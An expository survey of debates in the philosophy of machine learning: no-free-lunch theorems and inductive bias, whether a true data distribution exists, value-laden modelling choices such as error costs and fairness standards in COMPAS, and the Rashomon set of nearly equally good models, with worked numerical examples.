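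To test this, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image in which each pixel stood for one column. They then trained small convolutional networks on the images. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is true of photographs but meaningless for the tables. The networks still predicted well, and a theoretical limit on error based only on simplicity came close to their actual error. In another test, untrained GPT-2 language models with random settings produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would. They also combined a small image network with a large one, adding a penalty for relying on the large one, and the pair did well with both small and large training sets.

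Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models. That seems right as a reply to people who cite the theorems as proof that every problem needs its own hand-made algorithm. But their conclusion doesn't produce an unbiased learner, since a preference for simple rules is a bias. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), on AI in physics, also concludes that developers can only choose which bias to have. An algorithm with weak assumptions is less likely to go wrong because an assumption is false, but it needs more data and may pick up accidental correlations.

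Later work has also refined the theorems. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers a version that assumes inputs are spread evenly over all possible cases, which is rarely true of real inputs. If most applicants belong to a few thousand of the billion possible types, the lender needs enough data only for those common types. The paper then proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven inputs, which shows that unevenness changes the limit but doesn't remove it.

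It is also unclear where the simplicity comes from. The world may be simple, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers whether part of the explanation lies in how people classify things, collect data and assemble data sets. The tables on flights and clicks exist because someone thought those columns would help with prediction. Which rules count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them, so the choice of language is part of the bias. If the lender's form had included a question on whether an applicant's answers about job and home match, the matching rule would also have needed only one question, and a preference for one-question rules would no longer have favoured income.

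Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of simple rules can't ultimately justify preferring them, because learning from past problems which bias works is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for responding to its surroundings. A creature that responds wrongly on any day dies. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can favour good rules only if the starting population was already uneven. In nature it probably was, because simple mechanisms arise by accident more often than complicated ones.

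Ebtekar and colleagues propose something close to a best learner, based on Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions with every computer program at once and gives more weight to shorter ones. What counts as short depends on the programming language, so they let it depend on all the information a learner can already reach, such as the files on its computer and the web. They prove that a rival can do substantially better than this method only if its code contains information about the data that the learner didn't have. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the best predictor would differ between learners with different information. Ebtekar and colleagues offer the method as an idealisation for theory, and they note that others, including Sterkenburg, have challenged the claim that Solomonoff induction is the ideal of inductive reasoning.

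Even if everyone agreed to prefer simpler models, ties would remain, because two models of the same type that score about equally well, like the lender's A and B, are likely to be about equally simple.

### Whether there is a true distribution to match

In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Benedikt Höltgen and Robert Williamson reject the idea of a true distribution for social data and ask what such a distribution could be. If it consisted of the actual frequencies in the whole population, such as the share of people with certain characteristics in the United States who commit a crime within a year, it would depend on how many years the population covers. Ten years and twenty years can give very different frequencies if few people share the characteristics, and nothing in the data makes either period the correct one.

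Their other example is about credit. Suppose that only three people among millions have a particular profile, which includes a very high income, and that two of the three happen to default. The true probability of default for this profile would then be 2/3. A lender that knew this would still be unwise to refuse the next applicant with this profile, because one more case could change the figure a great deal. The lender wants a pattern that holds across many profiles, which will differ from the exact frequencies.

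An experiment by Höltgen and Williamson supports the point about populations. They trained models to predict income from US census data for the four largest states, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017, and applied them to people surveyed in 2018. With carefully tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two training periods. Both periods are reasonable choices, and accuracy differed so little that there was almost no reason to prefer one.

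Höltgen and Williamson answer the objection that the theory explaining why machine learning works assumes a distribution. They give a theorem that makes no such assumption. It concerns a finite set of cases, some of which are drawn for training. If the model class has finite VC dimension and the training set is large enough, then in the great majority of possible draws every model's error on the training cases is close to its error on the rest. The income cut-off rules, for example, have VC dimension 1. With 30,000 training cases and at least as many others, the formula implies that fewer than 0.4% of the possible draws give any rule a gap of more than five percentage points between the two errors.

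Other guarantees also assume no distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one for a predictor that averages the probabilities given by several models and shifts weight towards those that have done well. The predictor is scored by log loss, which penalises low probabilities for what actually happens. If ten models start with equal weight, its total log loss is never more than about 3.3 bits above that of whichever of the ten turns out to have done best on the same applicants. This holds for any number of applicants and any sequence of outcomes.

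Höltgen and Williamson's theorem covers most ways of dividing the cases into a training set and the rest, but the lender's division isn't typical, because all its training cases lie in the past. The lender therefore still has to assume that its division isn't one of the rare bad ones, and a recession could make that assumption false. The advantage of their approach is that the assumption concerns two groups of real people, past and future applicants, whom the lender can eventually compare.

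Under this argument, a model can still be best for a specified population. If the lender chooses everyone who applies in the next two years, for example, some rule in its class will make the fewest costly mistakes for those people. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that no model is best independently of such choices. Their argument is limited to settings like credit, crime and employment. They accept that a true distribution can be a useful idealisation for dice and roulette wheels, whose frequencies stay the same whatever else one learns about them.

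### Theory-free learning and toy models

A related ideal, which *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) calls the theory-free ideal, is popular in science. It holds that researchers should minimise or even eliminate theory and rely on the data instead, and that machine learning finally makes this possible. A scientist quoted in one survey thought that researchers used to collect data to test a hypothesis but now derive the hypothesis from the data.

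Andrews replies that machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, which always needs concepts that the data don't supply. A researcher can't count two events as instances of the same thing without an idea of what that thing is. The lender, for instance, must decide whether a borrower who pays three months late has defaulted.

Andrews's main example of success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape is hard to predict from its sequence alone. The developers therefore also gave AlphaFold the sequences of related proteins. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein. The developers also supplied the known structures of similar proteins, so they had built in a good deal of evolutionary biology and chemistry.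 Andrews contrasts this with projects in which researchers suppress their assumptions and mistake quirks of the data for real structure and arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries.

How much of this one accepts depends on what "theory" means. Andrews uses the word broadly, for any background knowledge or way of thinking about the subject. Termine and colleagues reserve it for the theories of a particular science, such as physics or biology. In their view, researchers need these theories less to build a model than to apply it and interpret its results. The convolutional networks that predicted flight delays fit this description, since they contained no theory of aviation. But they did contain an inductive bias, so the data alone did not determine their predictions.

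Andrews also takes the no-free-lunch theorems to show that learners must assume the data suit their aims. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it implausible that users of machine learning depend on any such general assumption. The case against theory-free learning doesn't need a general one, because a specific assumption about borrowers or proteins already goes beyond the data.

Sullivan compares machine-learning models with toy models, which scientists deliberately keep very simple. The comparison helps to explain how a model with false assumptions can still be useful. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling represented a city as a checkerboard on which people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The model has no moving costs and no institutional racism, yet the board still ends up segregated. No real city works like this, but the model shows that a weak preference about neighbours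 can be enough to make a city prone to segregation.

Machine-learning models contain simplifications of the same kind. Sullivan's examples include the simplest neural networks, which treat their inputs as causally independent even when researchers know they aren't, and a skin-cancer detector that works on photographs reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. In Sullivan's view, such a model often shows only how something could work, and scientists need outside evidence to learn whether it does work that way. Understanding fails when a particular idealisation fails. Sullivan leaves a full account of such failure to later work but mentions several tests from the philosophy of science. One, from Michael Strevens, is that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

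### When the idealisation helps and when it misleads

Sullivan writes about the simplifications inside a model, but Strevens's test also applies to the idea that there is a best model. A physicist who assumes a frictionless plane knows what the assumption leaves out, can estimate how much it matters and can put friction back into the equations. The assumption is safe as long as the answer they want doesn't depend on friction.

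The idea of a best model can be useful in the same way. Estimation error and approximation error are defined by reference to two models that nobody has found, the best model in the class and the Bayes-optimal predictor. The distinction still helps a developer decide whether to collect more data or try a richer class.

The ideal works well for reading handwritten digits. Sterkenburg discusses a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 on postcodes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York. People agree about what almost every digit is, so the lowest possible error is a clear target. The network's design reflected knowledge about images, and its failures were easy to recognise. Some involved handwriting styles missing from the training set. Even here, someone had to judge that mail from Buffalo was representative enough.

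In Höltgen and Williamson's census experiment, training on data from one period or the other gave nearly the same accuracy, but about one prediction in ten changed noticeably. The idealisation that both periods are samples from one true distribution is therefore safe for claims about average accuracy but not for claims about particular people. By Strevens's test, a developer may ignore the choice of period when reporting that a model is right about 85% of the time, but must consider it before telling an applicant that the data show her to be a bad risk.

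The Austrian public employment service used a statistical model to help allocate job training, and it told critics that the predictions followed people's real chances on the labour market as far as possible. If that were true, objecting to the predictions would mean disputing the facts. But if the predictions depend partly on the choice of period, inputs and model class, the service owes people reasons for those choices. Its claim also assumes that each person has a true probability of finding work, which is itself open to question.

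The ideal can also make fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. If the selected model is close to the best possible predictor, any change made for fairness must move it away from the optimum. Höltgen and Williamson reproduce results from experiments by Höltgen and Oliver on three large data sets, in which leaving out a protected characteristic reduced the disparity between groups by 15% to 80%, while accuracy barely fell and sometimes rose. The results show that real models can be far enough from perfect for the trade-off not to apply, though they don't disprove the theoretical trade-off, which concerns a perfect predictor. A developer who believed the selected model was already close to perfect would have had no reason to look for the fairer one.

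A defender can keep the ideal by stating what it is relative to. The lender might claim that its model will have nearly the lowest total cost of any weighted-sum rule when applied to people who apply in the next two years, if a default counts five times as much as a lost customer. The lender can check part of that claim two years later, although it will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

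## The case that values fill the gap between data and model

The lender has to choose a class of rules and decide how much each kind of error counts before it can claim that its model will have nearly the lowest cost for next year's applicants. Its records of past loans don't determine these choices. Several philosophers argue that moral, social or practical values must play a part in them, and that even honest and careful developers therefore can't build a value-free learning program. Some of their arguments concern the assumptions a learner needs to generalize beyond its data, and others concern the consequences of being wrong.

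### Johnson's argument from underdetermination

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could in principle keep values out of a program used on real people. Johnson takes for granted that data can reflect past injustice and that companies may push engineers to put profit first.

Johnson's first premise is that learners need assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply, because of underdetermination. Johnson calls these assumptions canons of inference, and they play the same role as an inductive bias. Neither side of the debate denies this premise.

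The dispute is about which canons are acceptable. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that social values influence which problems scientists study, but want scientists to use only epistemic canons when they draw conclusions. Their usual list comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On this view, a program is value-free if its developers settle every design question by Kuhn's standards.

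Johnson's second premise is that nobody can cleanly sort canons into epistemic and non-epistemic ones. If so, developers can't use only the epistemic ones. Since every learning program needs canons, Johnson concludes that every such program is value-laden.

### Two arguments against sorting the assumptions

The second premise draws on work from the 1990s by the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's standards with a rival list taken from feminist work on science. Her list includes novelty, applicability to human needs, and ontological heterogeneity (a readiness to recognise several kinds of thing instead of one). Some of these conflict with Kuhn's standards. For instance, a new theory can't both agree with accepted theories and differ greatly from them. Johnson finds two arguments in this comparison.

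One concerns how to justify preferring consistency to novelty, or the reverse. In Johnson's account of Longino, feminists choose novelty because accepted theories have supported the oppression of women, while those who choose consistency accept the status quo, knowingly or not. If reasons like these settle which standard to use, the choice is social even when the chosen standard looks purely epistemic. Defenders of the ideal can't use epistemic standards to justify relying only on epistemic standards, because that would be circular.

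Johnson applies the argument to the choice between parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters, and non-parametric models, which can grow more complex as data accumulate. One developer may prefer a parametric model because it is simple, while another may prefer a non-parametric model because it is flexible. Johnson expects that both, if asked for a further reason, will appeal to the program's purpose and the setting in which people will use it, which depend on social and political facts.

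This argument shows that epistemic justification ends at some point, but not that social values must then guide the choice. Johnson acknowledges this, and suggests that a decision to stop asking for reasons has to be practical. Developers may also have a reason to choose one type of model that isn't obviously social, which is that it predicts better on held-out records.

The other argument, which Johnson calls the constitutive argument and finds more convincing, is about the nature of the standards. A theory's simplicity depends on its relation to the world, so in an unequal society a preference for simplicity can reproduce the inequality.

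The example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials hadn't accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, research on sleep aids and driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women who took it at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's reading, the researchers assumed a single kind of patient because that was simpler, and they assumed that patient was male because society treats men as the standard case.

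Johnson argues that a preference for simplicity can act as a proxy for a preference for existing social arrangements, just as a postcode can act as a proxy for race without anyone intending it.

The Ambien dose was wrong for women, and better evidence exposed the mistake. A critic could correctly call this an ordinary scientific error, but that doesn't explain why the simplification fitted men and not women, or why the mistake lasted two decades.

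The same thing can happen in model selection. Suppose a gap in employment predicts default among men but not among women, who have often taken parental leave. One statistical model gives the gap the same weight for everyone, while a larger one has an extra parameter that allows a different weight for women. With 1,000 records, BIC selects the larger model only if the extra parameter raises ln L by more than ½ ln 1000, or about 3.5.

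Say the gain is 5 when half the borrowers are women. The gain is roughly proportional to the number of women times the number of men, so with 100 women and 900 men it falls to about 1.8. BIC then selects the model that treats everyone alike, and the lender wrongly marks women down for their employment gaps. This happens because the lender made few loans to women in the past, even if nobody there now has any view about women.

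The example supports Johnson's claim that social conditions affect what an epistemic standard recommends. But it doesn't show that BIC is a social value, and the effect shrinks with more data. With 3,000 records in the same proportions, the gain would be about 5.4, above the 4.0 that BIC would require, so BIC would select the model with separate weights.

### Dotan's argument from accuracy

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan gives an argument for the role of values that covers all inductive reasoning. Dotan tries to answer the objections that values matter only in fields with obvious practical or political stakes, which supply many of the examples, or only because scientists are imperfect.

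In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) defines epistemic values as rules of thumb presumed to make the chosen theory more likely to be true. Learning algorithms count as ways of choosing theories because each picks the hypothesis that best fits the data by its own criterion. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. Dotan concludes from this that predictive accuracy isn't enough to favour one theory over others.

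For example, the lender's income rule and matching rule both fit the four known types of applicant, but neither predicts the unknown types better than a coin toss, on average, across the 16 ways those types could turn out.

The simplicity of the income rule is an epistemic reason to choose it only if simpler rules are more likely to be right, and across the 16 possibilities they aren't. Dotan therefore thinks the theorem challenges any purely epistemic justification for standards such as simplicity, and that the natural response is to use non-epistemic values. The lender might choose the income rule, for example, because its staff can explain it to rejected applicants.

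The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a natural way out need not be the only one, and non-epistemic values need not be moral or political. Sullivan notes in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that Dotan considers aesthetic values such as simplicity and doesn't explore the social consequences of choosing a model. For example, a lender that prefers the income rule for its elegance uses a non-epistemic value without making a social judgement.

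The argument also depends on averaging over all possible data sets, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject. Dotan maintains that choosing a theory still involves non-epistemic values when we consider only some data sets, as people do in practice. The argument relies heavily on this claim, because if the lender has evidence that repayment usually rises with income, it has an epistemic reason to prefer the income rule.

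### What each kind of error costs

Another argument starts from the fact that any prediction may be wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength they should require depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson gives the example of a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% might be acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but a self-driving car that relies on it to avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy.

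The risk of harm from such mistakes is called inductive risk. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by pointing out that scientists also run this risk when they accept methods, data and interpretations, before they reach a final conclusion. She also argued that scientists must consider the effects of being wrong because others treat their statements as authoritative.

Sullivan applies the idea to two neural networks trained in roughly the same way on labelled photographs. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, and the other tries to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces. The developers of the second network hoped to support a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that scientists need stronger evidence to accept that this network has found a real connection, because people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism,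 sexism and eugenics. But the networks also differ in their scientific support. Doctors already rely on the appearance of moles, while the link between faces and sexual orientation is controversial. Comparing the two networks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of social harm on the standard of evidence.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that values already matter while developers are building a model, before anyone decides whether to accept it. To train a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, developers must set a penalty for each kind of error, and they can't get these penalties from the training data. They must therefore judge how bad each error would be for the model's users, which Karaca regards as a social value judgement.

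A medical example shows how much can depend on the costs. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of having a disease. If it reports that the patient is healthy, the expected cost is p × c(miss), where c(miss) is the cost of missing the disease. If it reports the disease, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c(false alarm). Reporting the disease is therefore the cheaper option when

p > c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

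If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If both errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The model therefore classifies a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease as sick under the first threshold and healthy under the second, even though the patient's test results and the training data are the same.

Developers can't avoid making a value judgement by ignoring how serious different mistakes are, because a program that only minimises the number of mistakes treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

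Developers' choice of model also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose they test two models on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and compare both models with a rule that classifies everyone as healthy.

| Model | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if errors count equally | Total cost if a miss counts nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone healthy | 50 | 0 | 95% | 50 | 450 |
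| Model C | 15 | 25 | 96% | 40 | 160 |
| Model D | 5 | 75 | 92% | 80 | 120 |

Model C is best if misses and false alarms count equally, and model D is best if a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm. They tie when a miss is five times worse. A useless rule that declares everyone healthy is more accurate than model D, so Karaca considers accuracy a poor measure when one class is rare.

Karaca suggests other measures for such cases, including the F1 score, which combines the share of actual cancers that the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. Karaca holds that social values don't affect whether a measure is appropriate. The example makes that doubtful. The F1 score is 0.64 for model C and 0.53 for model D, so a developer who selects by F1 score would choose model C even if a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm. The choice of measure can therefore override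 the judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

Karaca also holds that measuring how well a model fits the test data is purely epistemic, and this claim is much easier to defend. People who disagree about how bad it is to miss a cancer can still agree that model C missed 15 of them, even though they disagree about whether that result is good enough.

Karaca uses the word "social" broadly. For a bank, the relevant values are financial risk-taking and financial security. The bank might calculate the right balance between them from its accounts without any moral reflection, but it would then leave out the applicants' losses. Karaca also limits the argument to models that developers optimise for a particular use. Physicists who model subatomic particles don't usually need to consider the consequences of errors in the same way, because the particles behave the same way whatever anyone uses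 the model for.

### Choices at other stages of development

Developers have to decide more than how serious each kind of error is. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developing systems to predict whether offenders will reoffend requires trade-offs that reflect values. Developers make these trade-offs when they choose the outcome to predict, the data, the form of the output and the standard of fairness. Biddle adds that such decisions can significantly affect people's lives, and that some groups may bear more of the effects than others.

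Nobody can observe every crime, so developers often predict rearrest instead of reoffending. Johnson cites the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, who warn that rearrest is an imperfect substitute because arrest data reflect systemic bias against Black people. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 18% and 12%. A model that predicts rearrest well will rate the first group as 1.5 times as risky as the second, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Testing the model on more arrest records won't reveal this error.

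The choice of data raises similar questions even when the aim of the research is fixed. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in US police stops by Emma Pierson and colleagues. Their records listed each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought this could cause errors, and suggested asking drivers or having a third party judge from the licence photograph. These methods can classify the same driver differently, so one data set may show bias where another doesn't. Sullivan argues that deciding which data are accurate involves political and social ideas about racial identity. The point is strongest where the methods measure different things. In a study of how officers treat people they see as Black, for example, the officer's perception may be the right measure.

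Developers also choose what the program reports. If it reports only "high risk" or "low risk", they must set the threshold and therefore the balance between the two kinds of error. COMPAS gives a risk score, which leaves more of the judgement to the court. As Johnson explains, a judge may use the score to decide on bail or to choose who should get help to avoid reoffending, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly thought that scientists should report only probabilities. But Johnson cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, so developers can't assume that courts will treat the scores as just one piece of information.

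The last of these choices is the standard of fairness. To see why the two standards in the COMPAS dispute conflict, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 reoffend in the first group and 300 in the second. The program's labels mean the same thing in both groups, since 70% of people labelled high risk reoffend and 20% of people labelled low risk do.

| | First group | Second group |
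|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 420 | 140 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 180 | 60 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 80 | 160 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 320 | 640 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 36% | 9% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 16% | 53% |

People in the first group who don't reoffend are about four times as likely to get the high-risk label as their counterparts in the second. The developer could equalize these rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then the labels would no longer mean the same thing in both.

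Johnson observes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute argue from social consequences. Critics want fewer false alarms among Black defendants, whom the justice system already treats more harshly. Defenders reply that judges without the program would probably make more biased decisions. That reply is partly empirical, and researchers could test that part by comparing judges' decisions with and without the program. But the comparison would not settle how to weigh a wrongful detention against a crime that detention would have prevented.

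The choice of fairness standard also depends on facts about the data. Johndrow and Lum aim for equal distributions of risk scores across racial groups because they distrust the arrest data. Johnson points out that the same standard seems wrong for men and women, since women commit fewer crimes overall. Developers therefore can't apply one standard of fairness to every case.

Similar choices affect how a whole field measures progress. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, discuss ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that was the basis for an annual competition. In 2012 a deep-learning system did so well in the competition that many researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Dotan and Milli argue that researchers also began to put more weight on tests with abundant data and computing power, where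 deep learning does best. Other types of model can do better on small data sets. The computing power behind major results had been doubling about every two years, but after 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, a roughly 130-fold increase in two years.

Dotan and Milli conclude that tests of this kind favour the centralisation of power and work against privacy and environmental sustainability. The ImageNet results can still be accurate, but the type of model that does best with millions of images may not do best with a hospital's 500 patient records.

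### Choices that define the problem and choices that answer it

Some of these choices define the problem and so determine what would count as the best model. Developers decide which outcome to predict and for which people, how much weight to give each error, and which standard of fairness to apply. Other choices, including the model class, the learning algorithm and the preference for simpler rules, are attempts to find that model.

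One way to tell whether a modelling choice is a value judgment is to ask whether new cases could show that it was a mistake by the standard already set. A lender that uses weighted sums may discover after two years that a richer class of models would have made fewer costly errors. But data from more patients cannot show that missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors can learn from data how patients fare after each kind of error, but someone still has to judge how much those outcomes matter.

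Karaca's argument about error costs and most of Biddle's examples concern how developers define the problem. The case for values is strong here, because nobody can train a disease classifier without deciding what counts as the disease and, at least implicitly, how bad each error is. But this case is compatible with the view that developers can find the best answer by purely epistemic means once they have defined the problem.

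Johnson and Dotan make the more ambitious claim that values also play a role in the search for an answer. Johnson explicitly treats the choice of which problems to study as outside the dispute, but Johnson's clearest examples from machine learning, the loss function and the standard of fairness, help to define the problem. The choice between parametric and non-parametric models is a better test of the ambitious claim, and the argument from justification is incomplete in that case.

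The boundary can shift during a project. A lender may begin by predicting whether borrowers will ever default, find that it can't do so accurately, and switch to predicting default within a year, changing the problem to suit the available answers. Breaking a tie between models can also change the problem. If models A and B have the same expected loss and a lender picks B because it refuses fewer first-time borrowers, the lender has in effect changed its loss function.

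## How many good models there are and how much they disagree

How much the choice between nearly tied models matters is a factual question. Researchers can't answer it from accuracy scores alone, as the example of models A and B showed. They have to find the good models for real problems and count the cases on which those models differ.

### The Rashomon set

The models that do nearly as well as the best one form the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory but plausible accounts of the same crime. Write L(h) for the loss of model h on a data set, L* for the lowest loss of any model in the class H, and ε for a chosen margin. Then the Rashomon set is

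R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L* + ε }.

If the best model in the class is wrong 15% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the class that is wrong at most 16% of the time.

The size of the set depends heavily on the margin and the class. Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, all with different incomes, and the class contains every possible rule. The best rule makes no mistakes on these records. A margin of 0.1 points also admits rules with one mistake, which gives 1,001 ways of deciding the 1,000 cases. A margin of 0.2 points adds another 499,500 ways, each with two mistakes. If the class contains only income cut-offs, there are at most 1,001 ways, however wide the margin.

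The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set, and a larger set can have a smaller ratio. The 500,501 ways above are a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that the unrestricted class allows. But if 50 of the 1,001 income cut-offs do nearly as well as the best, the ratio is about 5%. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) cites Semenova and colleagues, who found ratios above 10% on benchmark data sets, even with strict margins.

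*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends making the margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. For a lender whose accuracy figures have a standard error of about one percentage point, a margin of one or two points is reasonable.

### Three measures of disagreement

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline, the model a developer would normally deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched from the baseline to a single other model in the set.

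*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adds a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random agree about a given person. The paper defines it for models that one learning algorithm produces from different training samples. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extends it to any finite set of models.

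The table shows how four models treat five applicants.

| Applicant | Outcome | Baseline | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repaid | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| Ben | repaid | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| Carla | repaid | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| Dan | defaulted | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Eva | defaulted | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
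| Mistakes | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a margin of zero, the set contains the baseline, E and F. The choice among them affects Carla, Dan and Eva, so the ambiguity is 60%. Switching from the baseline to either E or F changes two of the five decisions, so the discrepancy is 40%. All three models agree about Ana and Ben, whose self-consistency is 1. For each of the others, the models split two to one, so only one of the three pairs agrees and the self-consistency is 1/3. The average over all five applicants is 0.6. With a margin of 20 points, the set also includes G.

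| Margin | Models in the set | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Average self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 20 points | 4 | 100% | 60% | 0.5 |

Ambiguity gives the highest figures because it counts a person if even one model gives them a different decision. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that it is often trivial to build a model that does nearly as well as another and differs from it on only one individual. If the model class includes every possible rule, reversing the decision on any one of the lender's 1,000 records adds only one mistake, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points already gives an ambiguity of 100%. An ambiguity figure therefore means little unless we also know the model class and how the researchers searched it.

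All three measures can miss conflicts between risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with identical yes-or-no predictions can give the same person very different probabilities. If one model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55% and another at 95%, both approve her with a cut-off of 50%, but only the second does with a cut-off of 5/6 (about 83%).

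### From Breiman's examples to systematic searches

The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name "Rashomon" from the film into statistics. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) considers an analyst who wants to predict an outcome with five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Breiman was criticizing statisticians who fit one statistical model and treat it as a description of how the data arose. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that they can't tell which model generated the data if many different ones are equally good.

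Researchers can now list every good model in some classes. Parikh describes an algorithm, TreeFARMS, that finds all the small decision trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, more than 1,000 trees come within 1% of the optimum.

Marx and colleagues studied predictions about individuals rather than explanations, using eight US data sets on rearrest and failure to appear in court. On one of the COMPAS data sets, with 5,380 people, the best linear model misclassified 32.7% of its training cases. Among models within one percentage point of that error, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no prediction only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error, plus the one-point margin, which is about 66% here. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to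 53%. In the data on violent rearrest, it was 73% for African-Americans and 37% for white people.

Marx and colleagues got these figures by searching, for each person, for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction. When they instead trained 1,100 models with a standard program, varying only its settings, the ambiguity on the same COMPAS data was 10% and the discrepancy 7%. Most of the disagreement the search found came from models that the standard program never produced.

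But other ordinary procedures produce plenty of disagreement. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, each a collection of decision trees, on resampled COMPAS data. A split of 83 models to 18 gives a self-consistency of about 0.7, and about half of the people in the test set fell below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, the models split about evenly. On a data set about income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. Cooper and colleagues didn't require the forests to be equally accurate, so their results don't strictly describe a Rashomon set.

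Neural networks raise a further problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Parikh reports that they found networks with similar scores on held-out data can behave very differently when the source of the data changes, and that even the choice of random seed matters. Testing on data from the old source can't reveal these differences. For example, the lender's debt rule and job-history rule agree on every record until somebody applies with high debts and a long career.

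Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness by training networks in groups of 100. Within each group, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training cases, which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training, or all three at once. On tabular data, varying the starting weights often gave the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement. The other two sources gave larger sets whose members agreed more, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree.

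Ambiguity also varied with the task. It reached about 50% on photographs of ten kinds of object, where the networks were about 86% accurate, but usually stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing, where they were about 93% accurate.

### Why good models disagree

Parikh groups the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The statistical causes are small samples and noise. With only 1,000 test records, for instance, the lender can't tell whether A is really better than B. Noise also has an indirect effect, because it makes complex models more likely to fit accidents in the data. Developers therefore turn to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models tends to be nearly as good as the best.

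Structural causes lie in the problem itself. The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, so models that treat such people differently can fit its data equally well. To tell these models apart, the lender would need data on applicants it would normally refuse, for example from a trial in which it approved some of them. More records of the borrowers it normally approves won't help. Another structural cause is a loss function with several separate low points, which can remain nearly equally good however much data the developer has.

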